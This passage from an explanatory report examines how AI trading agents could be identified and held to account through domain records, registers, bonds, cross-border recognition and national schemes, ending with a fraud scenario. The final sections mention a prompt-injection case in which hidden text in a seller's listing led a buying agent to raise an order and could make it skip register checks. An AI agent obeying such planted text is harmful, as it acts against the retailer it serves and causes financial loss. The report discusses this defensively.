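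The domain name system, the internet's address book, offers something in between. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* counts about half a dozen competing proposals to list agents in it. Verisign's mainly helps others find agents and learn how to connect to them. Identity Digital's DNSid is closer to what the wholesaler needs, because it ties each agent to a responsible party and is meant to keep that link traceable even after the domain changes hands. Groundmark, a project by the former head of the registrar Tucows, has no central register. The agent's domain record holds its public key, and an identity service that must disclose its methods vouches for the operator. The IETF held a special session on the subject in July 2026 but had not yet formed a working group.

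Domain name companies already run large registers across borders. But they also sell the names, as the title of CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name, and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It* indicates. Because they earn money from each new name, they have little reason to make names hard to get.

### Recognition abroad

An agent registered in one country will trade in many others. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's A-corps if they meet minimum standards. Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar they cite, worries that companies run by algorithms would move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that large economies can set conditions for access to their markets and to computing power.

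Shipping has had LoPucki's problem for decades. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, mostly for foreign owners attracted by low costs and light rules. The UN's law of the sea convention calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. But in a 1999 case about the tanker *Saiga*, the convention's tribunal held that a missing link doesn't entitle other states to refuse to recognise a ship's nationality.

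Ports have partly made up for lax ship registers. Their inspectors board foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. A 1992 convention on oil pollution requires insurance for tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. Member states must enforce this at their ports whatever the tanker's flag, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. AI agents don't have to enter ports, but marketplaces and payment systems could do the same job by requiring a bond from every seller's agent. It would then matter much less that an agent came from a lax register.

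Identity checks could also work without marketplaces. UNCITRAL's 2022 Model Law on identity management and trust services gives a foreign electronic identification the same legal effect as a domestic one, in states that enact it, if the method is at least as reliable. This is stricter than the flag rule in the *Saiga* case, because a state doesn't have to accept a poorly run register. The law also makes identity services liable, within limits they can set, to people who rely on them and lose money because the service failed in its duties.

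The 2022 Model Law covers the identity of people and organisations, so it wouldn't recognise an agent as such. It could still help a German court accept a Singapore credential as proof of which company stood behind the selling agent, which is nearly all the retailer needs. Like UNCITRAL's 2024 text on automated contracting, it has no force until a state enacts it, and it doesn't require anyone to use electronic identification.

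### What governments were doing in 2026

No national digital identity system in force covered AI agents by early November 2026, according to Blycha and colleagues. Some countries were getting close:

- **Vietnam.** A draft law that went to the National Assembly in October would extend electronic identity to software and digital services, and link each to its owner or lawful manager.
- **Estonia.** The government is testing ID codes for AI agents and wants to be the first to give them digital identities.
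- **Singapore.** On 4 November the MP Tin Pei Ling called for a national identity system for agents. CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026) reports her argument that agents act on people's behalf and must be identifiable and accountable. The minister who replied, Jasmin Lau, said the government was working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026) adds that Singapore is exploring the domain name system as a way to track AI systems.

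Singapore could build on Corppass, which businesses use to authorise employees to deal with the government online. A wholesaler could add its selling agent as another authorised representative.

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems and their providers, but most purchasing agents probably fall outside it. The EU's digital wallet for people and companies can also carry proof of a mandate, but so far only a mandate held by a person or company.

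### Variant C with a seller nobody can find

Suppose the wholesaler behind the hidden text in variant C is a fraudster. The retailer's agent pays €190,000 in stablecoins, no kettles arrive, and the listing disappears. The law is entirely on the retailer's side, but what it gets back depends on what its agent required before paying.

| What the agent demanded | What the retailer knows afterwards | What it can probably recover |
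|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A wallet address | Nothing |
| An ERC-8004 entry | A wallet address and some reviews | Nothing |
| A Legal Entity Identifier | A company's name and address, and perhaps its parent | Whatever the company still has |
| An A-corp or AULA entry | The owner or responsible person, if the entry is true | Whatever a court can seize from them |
| An entry with a €50,000 bond | The same, and who issued the bond | Up to €50,000, less if there are other victims |
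| A marketplace that holds the money until delivery | The seller's account details | €190,000 |

Registration with verified details would still deter some fraudsters, who would have to set up a company and risk exposing a real owner. A determined fraudster would pay somebody else to appear as the owner. A €50,000 bond might not stop him either, since this order alone would leave him €140,000 ahead.

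If the fraudster did ship 5,000 real kettles, the marketplace would release the money on delivery and the retailer would bear the usual €81,000 loss. A register would help more here, because the retailer could sue the person named in it for deception. The retailer would also need its own copy of the listing, since none of these registers would have kept one.

The retailer can't leave the check to the buying agent, because the hidden text that raised the quantity could also make the agent skip the register. The retailer's payment software should refuse to pay any seller that isn't on an approved register, whatever the agent has agreed to.
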